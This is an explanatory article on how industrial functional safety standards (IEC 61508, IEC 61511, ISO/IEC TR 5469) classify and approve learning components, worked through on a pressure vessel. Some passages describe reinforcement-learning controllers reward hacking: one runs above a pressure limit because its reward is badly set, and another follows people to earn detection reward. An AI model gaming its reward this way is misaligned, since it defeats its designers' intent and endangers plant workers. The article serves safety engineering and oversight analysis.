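# How industrial functional safety standards certify components that learn, and what frontier AI oversight can borrow

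## What functional safety certifies and where learning enters

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. It applies to machines, plants and vehicles that rely on sensors, electronics and software to prevent accidents. Its main document is IEC 61508, a seven-part standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Several industries have derived standards from it, including IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. These standards were written mainly for hardware and for software that programmers write line by line, whereas machine learning produces behaviour from data or from trial and error. Anyone who wants a learning component approved has to start from the existing requirements and the reasons for them.

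In a pressure vessel that separates gas from liquid, an ordinary controller moves an outlet valve to hold the pressure steady. This controller is part of the basic process control system, which runs the plant day to day. A second system, which process engineers call a safety instrumented system, has a pressure sensor, a small safety controller and a shutdown valve on the inlet. Its only job is to stop the inflow if the pressure rises past a set limit, the trip point, at which the safety controller closes the shutdown valve. Engineers keep this system separate from the ordinary controller because a fault in that controller is one of the dangers it must guard against.

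The gas under pressure is the hazard, a potential source of harm. The hazardous event is the pressure rising above what the steel can withstand, which may begin with the outlet valve sticking shut. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. It can't be reduced to zero, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. In practice, this level is set as a number. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, her course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, writes that an offshore oil platform may lose a main safety function, such as its control room or escape ways, no more than once in 10,000 years. She adds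 that any such threshold implies accepting some deaths, even if they are rare.

A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. The vessel's safety function is to close the inlet on high pressure, and its safe state is a closed inlet. Thicker steel would also protect the workers, but it would not count as functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything. IEC (2004), in an introductory guide to the standard, makes the same distinction for an electric motor. It counts a thermal sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat as functional safety, but not heat-resistant insulation against the same hazard.

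Two requirements define every safety function. The first is what it must do, such as close a particular valve within a set number of seconds when the pressure reaches a given level. The second is how reliably it must do this.

### The four levels

The second requirement is a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades, with SIL 4 the strictest. Each grade corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, which engineers express in one of two ways depending on how often the plant needs the function. If the plant needs it less than once a year on average, as with the vessel's shutdown function, they use the probability that it fails when called upon. If the plant needs it more often, or continuously, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

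| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

If the shutdown function has a failure probability of 0.005, which lies in SIL 2, it fails about once in 200 demands. If the outlet valve sticks shut once a year, the vessel will exceed its pressure limit about once in 200 years. That may still be too often, and plants usually divide the required risk reduction among several independent safeguards, such as a mechanical relief valve alongside the shutdown system.

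A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor through controller to valve. A "SIL 2 sensor" is shorthand for a sensor suitable for use in a SIL 2 function. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and run a function that meets it, though many railway signalling functions do.

### Wear and design flaws

For hardware, such numbers come largely from wear. Nobody can predict when a particular spring will fatigue, a seal will stick or a sensor's electronics will fail, but a large enough population of similar parts fails at a fairly stable rate. These are called random failures. If a single device fails dangerously and silently at a constant rate λ per hour, and technicians test it every T hours, the average probability that it won't work when needed is roughly λT/2. For a shutdown valve with one such failure per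 million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours), that is about 0.0044. Testing the valve twice a year halves this probability without changing its failure rate.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in a specification, design or procedure, and only changing what caused it removes the failure. An engineer may have entered the trip point in the wrong unit, or chosen an actuator too weak to close the valve against full flow. Every copy of the system then has the same flaw. Installing a second, identical safety controller protects against a burnt-out circuit in the first but not against a wrong trip point, because both controllers are set to the same wrong pressure.

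Software fails only systematically. The computer running it ages, but the program always computes the same result from the same inputs and internal state, so it has no wear-out rate to measure. Chance affects only how often the plant produces the conditions that expose a flaw, and nobody knows that frequency for an undiscovered flaw.

This was an obstacle when programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s. Until then, simple electromechanical relays had carried out the safety logic, and many engineers doubted that software could replace them. According to Lundteigen, they objected that software was less transparent than wiring, that its faults could go unnoticed for years, that it was too easy to alter, and that there was no accepted way to develop it. IEC 61508 addresses these objections by listing techniques for specifying, designing, coding and checking software, and marking them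 as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended for each SIL. For example, automated checking of error-prone parts of a programming language carries no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A team that skips a highly recommended technique has to explain why. Manufacturers add further restrictions. ABB, which makes industrial controllers, bans loops in safety programs written in one of the languages it supports.

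The tables give no failure probability for any technique. A SIL 3 claim for software therefore rests on the profession's judgement that, after this much rigour, any remaining design flaws have a negligible effect compared with the hardware failures that engineers can count.

Rigour also has to cover the system's whole life, because people can introduce a flaw at any point. IEC 61508 sets out a safety lifecycle of 16 phases. For the vessel, specialists first identify what could go wrong, decide how much risk reduction the plant needs and assign a SIL to each safety function. They record the result in a safety requirements specification, which someone must keep up to date for as long as the system exists. Designers build to that specification, and the plant owner validates the finished system on site before start-up. The system then operates, often for 10 to 30 years, while technicians test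 it regularly and the calculations are redone using the failures they actually find. A modification sends the work back to whichever earlier phase it affects. Even swapping the pressure sensor for one with a different measuring range may reopen the hazard analysis.

### Who approves

No single authority approves safety systems. In a process plant, the owner is responsible for them, and people from outside the design project carry out a functional safety assessment. At least one assessment must take place before start-up, and others follow during operation, for example every five years. According to Lundteigen, one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend one or two days on visits and interviews, with spot checks on the main documents. A review this short can only work if the lifecycle is already well documented. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic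 safety-related systems* (2026), the coming third edition of the standard's first part, adds requirements on levels of independence for this kind of work. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, and it is still in development.

Certification bodies mostly certify products. The German TÜV companies and the firm exida assess a sensor or safety controller against IEC 61508 and issue a certificate to its manufacturer. Buyers rely heavily on these certificates, but neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 requires them. Risknowlogy's *IEC 61511 Does NOT Require SIL-Certified Devices* describes certification as a practical shortcut for plant owners who lack the time or expertise to assess every device. IEC 61511 instead requires that a device suit the application, be reliable enough for the SIL and be supported by evidence.

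The certificates vary in quality. Intertek (2026), itself a certification company, advises buyers to ask for the assessment report behind a certificate and to check whether the certifier is accredited. exida goes further and holds that a certificate with only a report of general compliance does not satisfy IEC 61508. It calls for a full safety case, a structured argument with evidence that addresses each of the standard's requirements. Both firms sell such work and so have an interest in recommending it, but the advice is sound for a learning component because the assumptions behind its certificate matter more than the grade on it.

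Road vehicles follow other routes. In the European Union, a government type-approval authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can test vehicles and order recalls afterwards. European manufacturers also self-certify most machinery by signing a declaration of conformity.

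### When a voluntary standard binds

IEC 61508 is voluntary, but contracts and regulators can give it force. Most often, a buyer writes the standard into the purchase specification. A regulator can also use it as a benchmark. English law requires operators to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase that goes back to a 1949 coal-mining judgment, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive measures compliance against IEC 61508, according to *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*. Under this duty, an operator may leave out a further safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

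European Union law has a more formal mechanism, the harmonised standard. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes how a standard gains this status. A European standard gets an annex that ties it to a piece of legislation, and once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, manufacturers can use it to demonstrate that they comply with that legislation. IEC 61508 itself is not harmonised under any EU directive (Gofore, *Understanding IEC 61508*, 2025). Where an industry has its own standard, that standard normally takes precedence over the general one.

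### What a learning component is

A machine-learning component begins as a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm runs examples through the function and adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit. Developers hold back some of the data to test the result. They install the trained model, which turns readings into an output. On the vessel, such a model might use temperatures, flows and liquid level to predict the pressure ten minutes ahead.

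Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and reward to choose actions over time. The rule that it learns, from readings to actions, is the policy. After each action the algorithm receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts the policy to make the long-run total as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

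The algorithm is attractive because nobody has to supply the correct valve position for each moment. However, it must try positions whose effects it has not yet learned, so engineers like to begin in a simulator.

An RL policy could replace the vessel's ordinary controller, with the reward r = q − k·max(0, p − p₀), where q is gas throughput in tonnes per hour, p is the pressure in bar, p₀ is the highest pressure the operators accept, and k sets the penalty for exceeding it. If running one bar above p₀ adds two tonnes an hour to throughput and k is 1, the policy earns more reward above the limit, and a well-trained one will run there. The designers made a systematic error in the reward, and no component has broken.

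Approval depends a great deal on when the learning happens. Offline learning is training that is finished before the component is approved and put into service. A policy trained offline still reacts to every change in the readings, but the rule by which it reacts stays fixed. Online learning changes the component's behaviour while it is in service. Retraining a model every year, then testing and approving the new version before it replaces the old one, is offline learning done repeatedly. (Machine-learning researchers also use "offline reinforcement learning" more narrowly, for training on recorded data alone.)

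### Two difficulties

An assessor can read the trip logic in the vessel's safety controller: if the pressure passes this value, close that valve. The assessor can also trace each requirement through design and code to a test, and back again. With a trained model, much of this chain from requirement to test is missing. Its developers can specify the task, but the detailed behaviour comes from the training data, which Lundteigen describes as an implicit specification, vaguer than a written one.

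Incomplete testing is not unique to components that learn. IEC acknowledged in 2004 that engineers cannot in practice test all the behaviour of complex electronic systems. With conventional software, they can partly compensate by reading the code, but they can learn almost nothing from reading the parameters of a large neural network. Data cannot easily fill the gap either, because a model is only as good as the cases it was trained on, and a well-run pressure vessel may go years without a dangerous pressure rise. The problem is less severe for a formula with three fitted constants than for a deep network. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, where a known physical law links inputs to outputs, the model can be transparent and complete enough to show that it meets functional safety requirements.

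The other difficulty is that behaviour may move away from what was tested. A component that learns online changes by design, and each update takes it further from the version the assessors examined. The same text warns that repeated learning from everyday operation can give too much weight to common conditions and too little to extreme but critical ones. On the vessel, months of calm running could weaken the response to a pressure surge without anyone noticing, because that response is never needed during calm running.

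Offline learning prevents that, because the rule does not change after testing. But the plant still changes. A new well may send wetter gas, or a technician may fit a different sensor, and the model then receives readings unlike those in its training data. Myklebust and colleagues call this data drift and count it among the problems that can arise in operation even when a component complied with the safety standards when it entered service.

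## Classifying a learning component under IEC 61508

Before assessors can judge a learning component, they have to decide which requirements apply to it. The current edition of IEC 61508 offers little guidance, because it dates from 2010 and its software part has only one table row about artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024, assessors have also had a classification scheme in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. A third edition of IEC 61508, still in development, adopts part of that scheme.

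### The row on artificial intelligence

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software, and its Table A.2 lists techniques for designing software architecture. Row 5 is "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and row 6 is "dynamic reconfiguration". Neither is recommended or discouraged at SIL 1, and both are "not recommended" from SIL 2 up.

A developer can still use a technique rated "not recommended", but only by justifying the choice in writing during safety planning and getting the assessor's agreement. Leaving out a "highly recommended" technique requires much the same.

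Engineers often take row 5 to cover AI in general. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, reads it this way and concludes that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1. The post gives excessive complexity as one of the main objections.

The standard's own description of the technique is much narrower. The first edition of Part 7, a catalogue of techniques, describes software that forecasts faults from trends, corrects them and supports maintenance and supervision (IEC, 2000). Engineers may derive the software's rules directly from the specification and check them against it. The entry cites a 1986 paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which apply rules that people have written. It also refers to a warning elsewhere in the catalogue that a safety system should normally discard faulty data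 rather than try to repair it.

So row 5 concerns a program that corrects faults by itself inside a running safety system. A neural network that recognises a person in a camera image does not do this. The catalogue's entry on independent monitors cites a paper on using AI techniques to improve software safety, which is hard to reconcile with a general ban on AI. The 2010 edition kept the sentence about AI supporting supervisory actions, and Analog Devices quotes it as a sign that the guidance could change.

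The narrow reading gives a developer only limited help, because all the other tables in Part 3 still apply. An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards text assesses them row by row, treating the code that runs a neural network separately from the trained model. Most techniques suit the code, such as the mathematical libraries. For the model, the annex rates coding standards as very difficult to apply and formal verification (mathematical proof) as hardly possible for a whole AI system. Tracing requirements can fail at the first step, because a requirement to detect every pedestrian, for example, needs a definition of everything a pedestrian can look like, including a person in a wheelchair.

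Row 6, dynamic reconfiguration, originally had nothing to do with learning either. IEC describes it as moving a program onto the working parts of a computer after another part fails. But the Bureau of Indian Standards text includes the example of a robot that changes its network's parameters through its own learning, and distinguishes this from regular updates under a managed process. On that interpretation, row 6 is the one that counts against online learning at SIL 2 and above. The text marks both rows as under review for a future edition.

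Railways have a more explicit rule. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, has a row for "artificial intelligence and machine learning", so nobody can argue that it covers only fault correction. A draft amendment by the European standards body CENELEC (2026), *Railway Applications*, leaves the recommendations unchanged, on the grounds that AI standards are too immature to justify looser ones. It does make clear that the row applies to functions that run on the railway and not directly to development tools. It also names four problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development can yet be relied on to solve:

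- obtaining training data that are complete and accurate enough
- verifying software whose structure nobody can analyse
- confirming that the model has learned the right function
- coping with adversarial attacks and with models that have learned correlations without causes

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 is guidance. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that it contains no mandatory requirements, but that courts and other outside organisations still use such documents to find out what the profession regards as good practice.

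The scheme gives each component two grades. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how closely the component touches a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far known methods can show that it is safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards text combines them in its Table 1, where footnotes to the usage levels restrict learning:

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Learning allowed |
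|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | Offline only |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make decisions automatically | Offline only |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Offline only |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot | Offline only |
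| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Offline only |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough segregation and control to have no effect on it | Offline or online |

Level B1 would cover an AI coding tool that writes the pressure vessel's shutdown logic. The tool never runs on the plant, but the logic it writes closes the valve without human approval.

A component is in class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards cover only part of what is necessary, but developers can identify additional methods for the rest. In class III, no known methods cover the rest. At levels A1 to C, Table 1 assigns class I components to the existing standards and class II components to "an appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to assemble. It gives no route for class III components.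 At level D the class makes no difference, because the existing standards can deal with the segregation.

The class depends largely on whether people can understand the component's parameters. If an engineer chose them by hand, as in a simple linear formula, the component is usually in class I. It can also be in class I if an algorithm fitted them to data and engineers then analysed and verified the result. The parameters of large neural networks are usually too hard to understand for class I. Parts of a single component can be in different classes, with its software libraries in class I and the trained model in class II or III.

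To tell class II from class III, the Bureau of Indian Standards text divides the work into acquiring data, training the model and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer lists the properties the component needs, finds methods to achieve them and sets criteria for accepting the results. One such property is robustness, which means that small disturbances in the input do not change the output. Another concerns domain shift, where conditions in service differ from those in the training data.

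The text has two worked examples, a car's camera system that recognises its surroundings and a warehouse robot that stops when something comes too close. On the robot, a neural network turns camera images into a map of distances, and ordinary software checks the map and stops the motor if necessary. Both networks are classified as A1 and class II. For the car, the training data must cover daytime driving on different road types and in different weather. Two people label each image independently, and a third relabels a random 10%.

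These examples make class II look easier to reach than it should be. Each gives the analysis for only one property. For the robot, the text states that the same analysis applies to the other properties, and it lists criteria such as "pixel level KPIs" (key performance indicators) without setting values. An assessor who accepted this would know that methods exist, but not whether the network had met the criteria. A real submission needs a method, a threshold and a result for every property.

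### Four components on the pressure vessel

Suppose a neural network that predicts the vessel's pressure also closes the inlet valve if the prediction is too high. It carries out the safety function and decides by itself, so its usage level is A1. Its class depends on the evidence available. If the developers can define the range of operating conditions, produce enough examples of dangerous pressure rises and test the response to faulty sensors, they can argue for class II. If nobody can say which kinds of pressure rise the data should contain, the network is class III and has no route to approval at this level. The same type of network could therefore be class II on a well-understood vessel and class III on a chemical reactor that nobody can model properly.

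A second network could monitor how quickly the shutdown valve moves during tests and warn technicians when it starts to stick. This is a diagnostic aid inside the safety system, at level A2. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the evaluation can change with the importance of the diagnosis, and the valve shows why. With yearly tests, the valve has an average failure probability of about 0.0044, in the SIL 2 range. If the owner claims that the network finds 80% of these failures soon after they occur, the figure drops to about 0.0009, in the SIL 3 range, and the claimed improvement depends entirely on the network. If the owner claims no improvement, a missed warning leaves the plant as safe as it was without the network.

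The third component is an optimiser that replaces the vessel's ordinary controller and runs it closer to the pressure limit to increase throughput. It belongs to the basic process control system and has no part in the shutdown function, but it can change how often the plant needs that function. This puts it at level C, for which the text's example is a changed demand rate. At one demand a year, the shutdown function's failure probability of 0.005 meets SIL 2. If the optimiser causes a demand every month, engineers have to grade the function by its dangerous failures per hour instead. With yearly testing, a probability of 0.005 corresponds to about 1.1 failures per million hours, which is only SIL 1, so the shutdown system no longer meets its target even though it hasn't been changed.

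A controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL) would usually belong at level C or higher. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also suggests moving some components that are hard to test to level C. Engineers may have no reliable source of right answers against which to check the outputs of a system trained by RL. They can compare the component with a well-tested alternative, or change the design so that the safety function no longer depends on it, which in effect moves it to level C.

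A segregated optimiser might reach level D if it runs on its own computer and only proposes a target pressure, while a small fixed program keeps the target within a narrow band. The hazard analysis would assume the highest demand rate that any sequence of targets within the band could cause. An assessor could then accept that the optimiser has no effect on the safety function beyond what the analysis already covers. The optimiser may keep learning because this argument depends on the fixed program and the separation. If operators later widen the band without redoing the analysis, the argument no longer holds, and the component drops to level C, which allows only offline learning.

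Most of the argument over an online-learning controller will therefore be about whether it belongs in level C or level D. TR 5469 mentions segregating a component with a sandbox, which confines a program, or a hypervisor, which keeps programs on the same computer apart. Either can stop an optimiser from corrupting the shutdown software but not from running the vessel at a higher pressure, which is why level D also requires control over the component's behaviour.

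### Why approval ends the learning

Table 1 restricts online learning by usage level, whatever the technology class. A pressure formula with three fitted constants may be in class I because any engineer can read it. If it refits those constants every night from the day's data, it becomes an online learner, and the table does not allow it at levels A1 to C.

With conventional software, engineers usually design a separate safeguard for each risk and check it on its own. The Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that a trained model doesn't allow this, because data added to deal with one risk can change how the model handles another. An update that improves the response to wet gas might weaken the response to a stuck valve. Developers can repeat every test before releasing an offline update, but an online learner may act on its new rule before anyone has repeated any of them.

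However, a model that never adapts may become less accurate as the plant changes. The same text recommends that systems detect such drift and adapt to it, but warns that adaptation raises further safety questions, such as when it is safe to install an update and how to detect one that has failed.

RL is also prone to reward hacking, where an algorithm finds a way to earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which might learn to follow the same people and miss critical events elsewhere. One suggested remedy is an independent system that checks the claimed rewards and learns to counter reward hacking, although this adds a second learning component to assess. The other suggested remedy is a separate reward function, trained in advance on the desired outcome alone.

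When reward hacking appears in offline training, developers have a chance to find it before approval, but a component that learns online can start reward hacking years after it was approved.

The other problem is safe exploration, since some of the actions that an RL algorithm tries may be dangerous. If engineers forbid them, the algorithm can learn less about danger. According to the text, software that controls process parameters and explores at random, without being properly disconnected from the dangerous process, poses risks at least as great as those from robots and drones. On the vessel, the algorithm would have to approach the pressure limit or rely on a simulator to learn what happens there.

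Learning in service has a precedent in a safety-related role. Ladkin describes NASA flights in the early 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter whose controls included a neural network, intended to let the pilot keep flying normally after losing some control surfaces, for example through battle damage. In this kind of adaptive control, the network can keep adjusting during flight, and engineers checked such designs with large numbers of randomly varied simulations. The flights were experiments over a thinly populated desert with a pilot on board, so they show that engineers can contain the risk of online learning under special conditions, but not how to approve it for unattended use in a plant.

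Ladkin's main objection is that TR 5469 does not describe adaptive controllers at all. He reads it as describing AI components that answer queries or make predictions, whereas an adaptive controller sends commands that change the conditions it then measures. The passages he quotes differ somewhat from the published wording, and he concedes that they mention prediction only as an example. But the published text supports his wider point. According to a note, its three-stage diagram omits the feedback loops of systems that change the real-world situation, and both of its worked examples concern perception. Developers of a learning controller therefore get a clear restriction from Table 1 but little help with the analysis behind it.

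The restriction is less firm than the table suggests. Table 1 is labelled as an example, and elsewhere the Bureau of Indian Standards text calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses self-changing systems at levels A to C. A developer could in principle argue for an exception, but would have to explain why evidence about today's component will still hold after the component changes. TR 5469 provides no method for showing this.

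### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508, still unpublished in mid-November 2026, will bring AI into the standard's scope. IEC's list of changes to Part 1 includes a clarification on AI as a "software technology class". Part 1 relies mainly on references to other guidance for the details.

The 2025 drafts adopt the three technology classes and define them in Part 4. The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I software and, in combination with the new technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. Class III appears only in a note about hardware, which allows a SIL for the computer that runs such software, though the model itself could not have one.

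In the draft of Part 3, IEC states the scope differently. It applies the standard to class I and then lists classes II and III after a semicolon, without a verb. A reader could conclude that all three classes are in scope, or that some words are missing. At levels A1 to C, the difference matters less than it may seem, because including class III would not supply the missing methods. The ambiguity could still cause disputes over contracts that simply require compliance with IEC 61508, though the final text may resolve it.

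TS 22440 is meant to supply the additional requirements for class II. BSI, the British standards body, says that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it and that it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a development tool. Its third part, which contains examples, was still at the committee stage when its comment period closed on 10 April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440 and keeps the 2025 wording of Part 1, developers of class II components will have to meet requirements that have not yet been published.

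Neither draft scope mentions online learning. Both adopt the technology classes from TR 5469 but omit the usage levels, which the restriction on learning is tied to, and refer readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. BSI's description of TS 22440 lists adaptive learning as an AI capability but gives no rule for it. For now, a developer who wants a component to keep learning at levels A1 to C has to persuade an assessor to allow it against the advice of Table 1. At SIL 2 and above, the assessor can also cite row 6 of the 2010 table.

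## Placing a learning controller among a plant's protection layers

Process plants have run uncertified controllers next to dangerous equipment for decades. The ordinary controller on the pressure vessel has no SIL, and nobody wrote its software to the tables in IEC 61508. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, permits this if the owner claims little or no protection from the controller and obtains the protection elsewhere. An owner can install a controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on the same terms, at usage level C or D. An owner who claims no protection from it does not have to prove that it is safe but must estimate how often it will force the other safeguards to act. That estimate can become wrong after approval if the controller keeps learning.

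The first edition of the standard set out the rules (IEC, 2003). The second edition, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, was still listed as the current text in a February 2026 catalogue entry (IEC, 2026).

### Keeping the controller apart

If the owner does not intend to qualify the basic process control system to IEC 61511, the designers must keep it separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety instrumented system. The two systems may still exchange data. On the vessel, the learning controller may receive the shutdown system's pressure reading, but it must not be able to change the trip point.

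Running the learning controller on the safety controller's hardware is also impractical. Under IEC's rules, any software there that could harm a safety function has to meet the requirements for the highest SIL in the system. A neural network would then face all the difficulties of level A1 again.

Engineers often want to save money by sharing a sensor or valve between the control and shutdown systems. Suppose the vessel had only one pressure sensor and it stuck at a low reading. The learning controller would close the outlet valve further to raise the pressure, and the shutdown function would not trip because it used the same low reading. The standard rules out sharing a device whose failure would both disrupt control and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

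### From hazard study to SIL

The work starts with a hazard study, usually a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Specialists divide the plant into sections and combine process parameters, such as pressure or flow, with guidewords, such as "more", "less" or "reverse". For each combination they ask what could cause it and what would follow. Lundteigen applies the method to a separator much like the vessel here. For "more pressure", she identifies an outlet valve closing when it shouldn't as a cause and an explosion as a possible consequence.

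For a learning controller, the team has to add causes that a conventional controller does not have, such as a badly set reward or readings unlike the training data. Besides normal running, IEC requires the team to consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance and process upsets, the conditions on which a learning controller is likely to have the least data. The team must also write down its assumptions, including the probable demand rate. A demand is an occasion when the pressure would pass its limit unless a safeguard acted.

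The next step is often a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), a method that the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed. A protection layer is a safeguard that reduces the risk of an accident and earns credit only if it is independent of the others. For each initiating event, the team multiplies its yearly frequency by the probability that each layer fails:

accident rate = demand rate × p₁ × p₂ × …

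The team then adds up the rates for all the events that lead to the same accident and compares the total with the tolerable rate. If the total is too high, the team can add a safety function, and the size of the gap determines its SIL. In Lundteigen's example, a tank with the existing layers would explode once in 833 years, while the target is once in 10,000. Adding a shutdown function that fails one time in 20 brings this to once in about 16,700 years. That failure probability, 0.05, is in the SIL 1 range, so the new function must meet SIL 1.

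### How much an ordinary controller can count for

If a control system does not conform to the standard, a risk analysis may claim that it reduces risk by a factor of at most 10 as a protection layer. When the system is a cause of demands, the analysis must not assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. Both limits are at the weakest end of SIL 1. Lundteigen's reason for the first is that nobody can argue that an ordinary control system is more reliable than the minimum engineers expect of a safety function.

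The first edition of IEC 61511 required the control system's risk reduction factor to be below 10. Derbyshire (2016) notes in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means for the process industry* that the second edition allows exactly 10, which was already common practice. He found no other fundamental change to the clause that contains the failure-rate limit, except a new requirement to assess cyber security. An owner who wants to claim a factor above 10 has to design the control system to IEC 61511, and would then need to show that a learning controller meets a safety standard.

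The second edition also limits this credit to one protection layer if the control system started the event and two otherwise. Angela Summers, a safety consultant cited in Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, puts the resulting maximum at a factor of 100. Lundteigen's account of LOPA is stricter and gives the control system no credit for an event that began in it. Under either position, a learning controller that has just driven the pressure up cannot also count as the safeguard against it. The one layer that the second edition allows would have to be another part of the control system, such as an alarm with its own sensor.

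### A worked example

Suppose the owner estimates that the learning controller will cause 0.1 dangerous demands a year. The standard does not allow an estimate much lower than this. An independent high-pressure alarm alerts an operator, and this layer fails one time in ten. The owner can tolerate 0.00002 accidents a year from this cause, or one every 50,000 years.

The alarm leaves 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 demands a year for the shutdown function. The function may therefore fail on at most 0.00002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2%, of demands, which is SIL 2. It has to meet the 0.2% limit as well as the grade, because a shutdown function that fails on 0.5% of demands is also SIL 2 but would let the accident happen two and a half times as often as the owner can tolerate.

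Now the controller's behaviour drifts, either because it is learning online or because the plant has changed around a fixed policy. Demands rise to one a year, and the alarm leaves 0.1 a year for the shutdown function to handle. The shutdown function's permitted failure probability falls to 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 range. The safety system is unchanged, still passes its tests and still has valid certificates, but it now allows an accident once in 5,000 years.

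| Demands a year | Permitted failures of the shutdown function | Level | Accident rate if it still fails on 0.2% of demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | SIL 2 | Once in 50,000 years |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | Border of SIL 2 and SIL 3 | Once in 25,000 years |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | SIL 3 | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1 | 0.02% | SIL 3 | Once in 5,000 years |

Lundteigen chooses the stricter level when a value falls on the border between two levels. Under that rule, an increase from one demand every ten years to one every five is enough to require SIL 3.

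Raising a finished system from SIL 2 to SIL 3 is expensive. Technicians would have to test about ten times as often, and the higher level also brings stricter software requirements and can require more hardware. In the first edition, sensors and valves normally had to tolerate one failed device at SIL 2 and two at SIL 3; the second edition brought these rules into line with IEC 61508. Restoring the controller's earlier behaviour will usually be cheaper. Alternatively, the owner can assume one demand a year from the start and build the shutdown function to SIL 3, which requires extra equipment but allows for some drift in the controller's behaviour.

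The controller affects the shutdown requirement indirectly, which places it in level C. In a note to the clause on modifications, IEC advises owners to review any change to the control system for its effect on the "nature or frequency" of demands. A note carries less weight than a requirement, and this one assumes that someone proposes the change, whereas a controller that learns online changes without a request.

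How quickly demands develop can matter as much as how often they occur. The alarm's failure rate of one in ten assumes that the operator has enough time to respond. If the controller learns to run the vessel closer to the alarm limit and to move the valve faster, the operator may have two minutes instead of ten. Suppose the alarm layer then fails half the time. Even with demands still at 0.1 a year, the shutdown function can be allowed to fail on at most 0.04% of them, which requires SIL 3. If the pressure can rise faster than the shutdown valve closes, no SIL will help, because the function would be too slow even when it works.

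### Where the demand rate comes from

All of this depends on the 0.1, which is hard to justify. Lundteigen explains that many companies use standard frequencies for initiating events, drawn from expert judgement and operating experience, or take device failure rates from handbooks. Figures from conventional controllers and valves are little help in estimating how often a trained policy will fail. The limit of one in 100,000 per hour stops owners from assuming a lower rate, but it is no evidence that a particular controller does as well.

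Owners have had trouble with such estimates even for conventional equipment. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, operators of similar sites sent LOPA studies on overfilled tanks to the British regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill of fuel storage tanks* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. Most used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain. Some split an initiating event into several components, gave each an error probability and multiplied the probabilities as if the components were independent, which could make the event look unrealistically rare. Only one study tested how much its result depended on its inputs, and it varied only one of them.

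A team could easily repeat the multiplication error with a learning controller by multiplying the chance that the policy chooses a bad valve position by the chance that a check on the policy's inputs misses the problem. These failures may not be independent, because an unfamiliar gas mixture could cause both. The result's sensitivity to the demand rate is easy to test because, with the alarm unchanged, doubling the rate halves the permitted failure probability. A reviewer who sees a SIL 2 result should ask what demand rate would raise it to SIL 3, and how sure the owner is that the controller will stay below that rate.

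### Noticing the drift

The safety requirements specification must state the assumed sources of demand and the demand rate. During operation, the owner must record the actual rate and investigate the cause of each demand. Derbyshire reports that the second edition also requires owners to check that the assumptions in their hazard and risk studies still hold, but does not specify how often. IEC (2020) explains the changes by saying that users had focused too narrowly on a calculation and needed to manage the safety system's actual performance over time.

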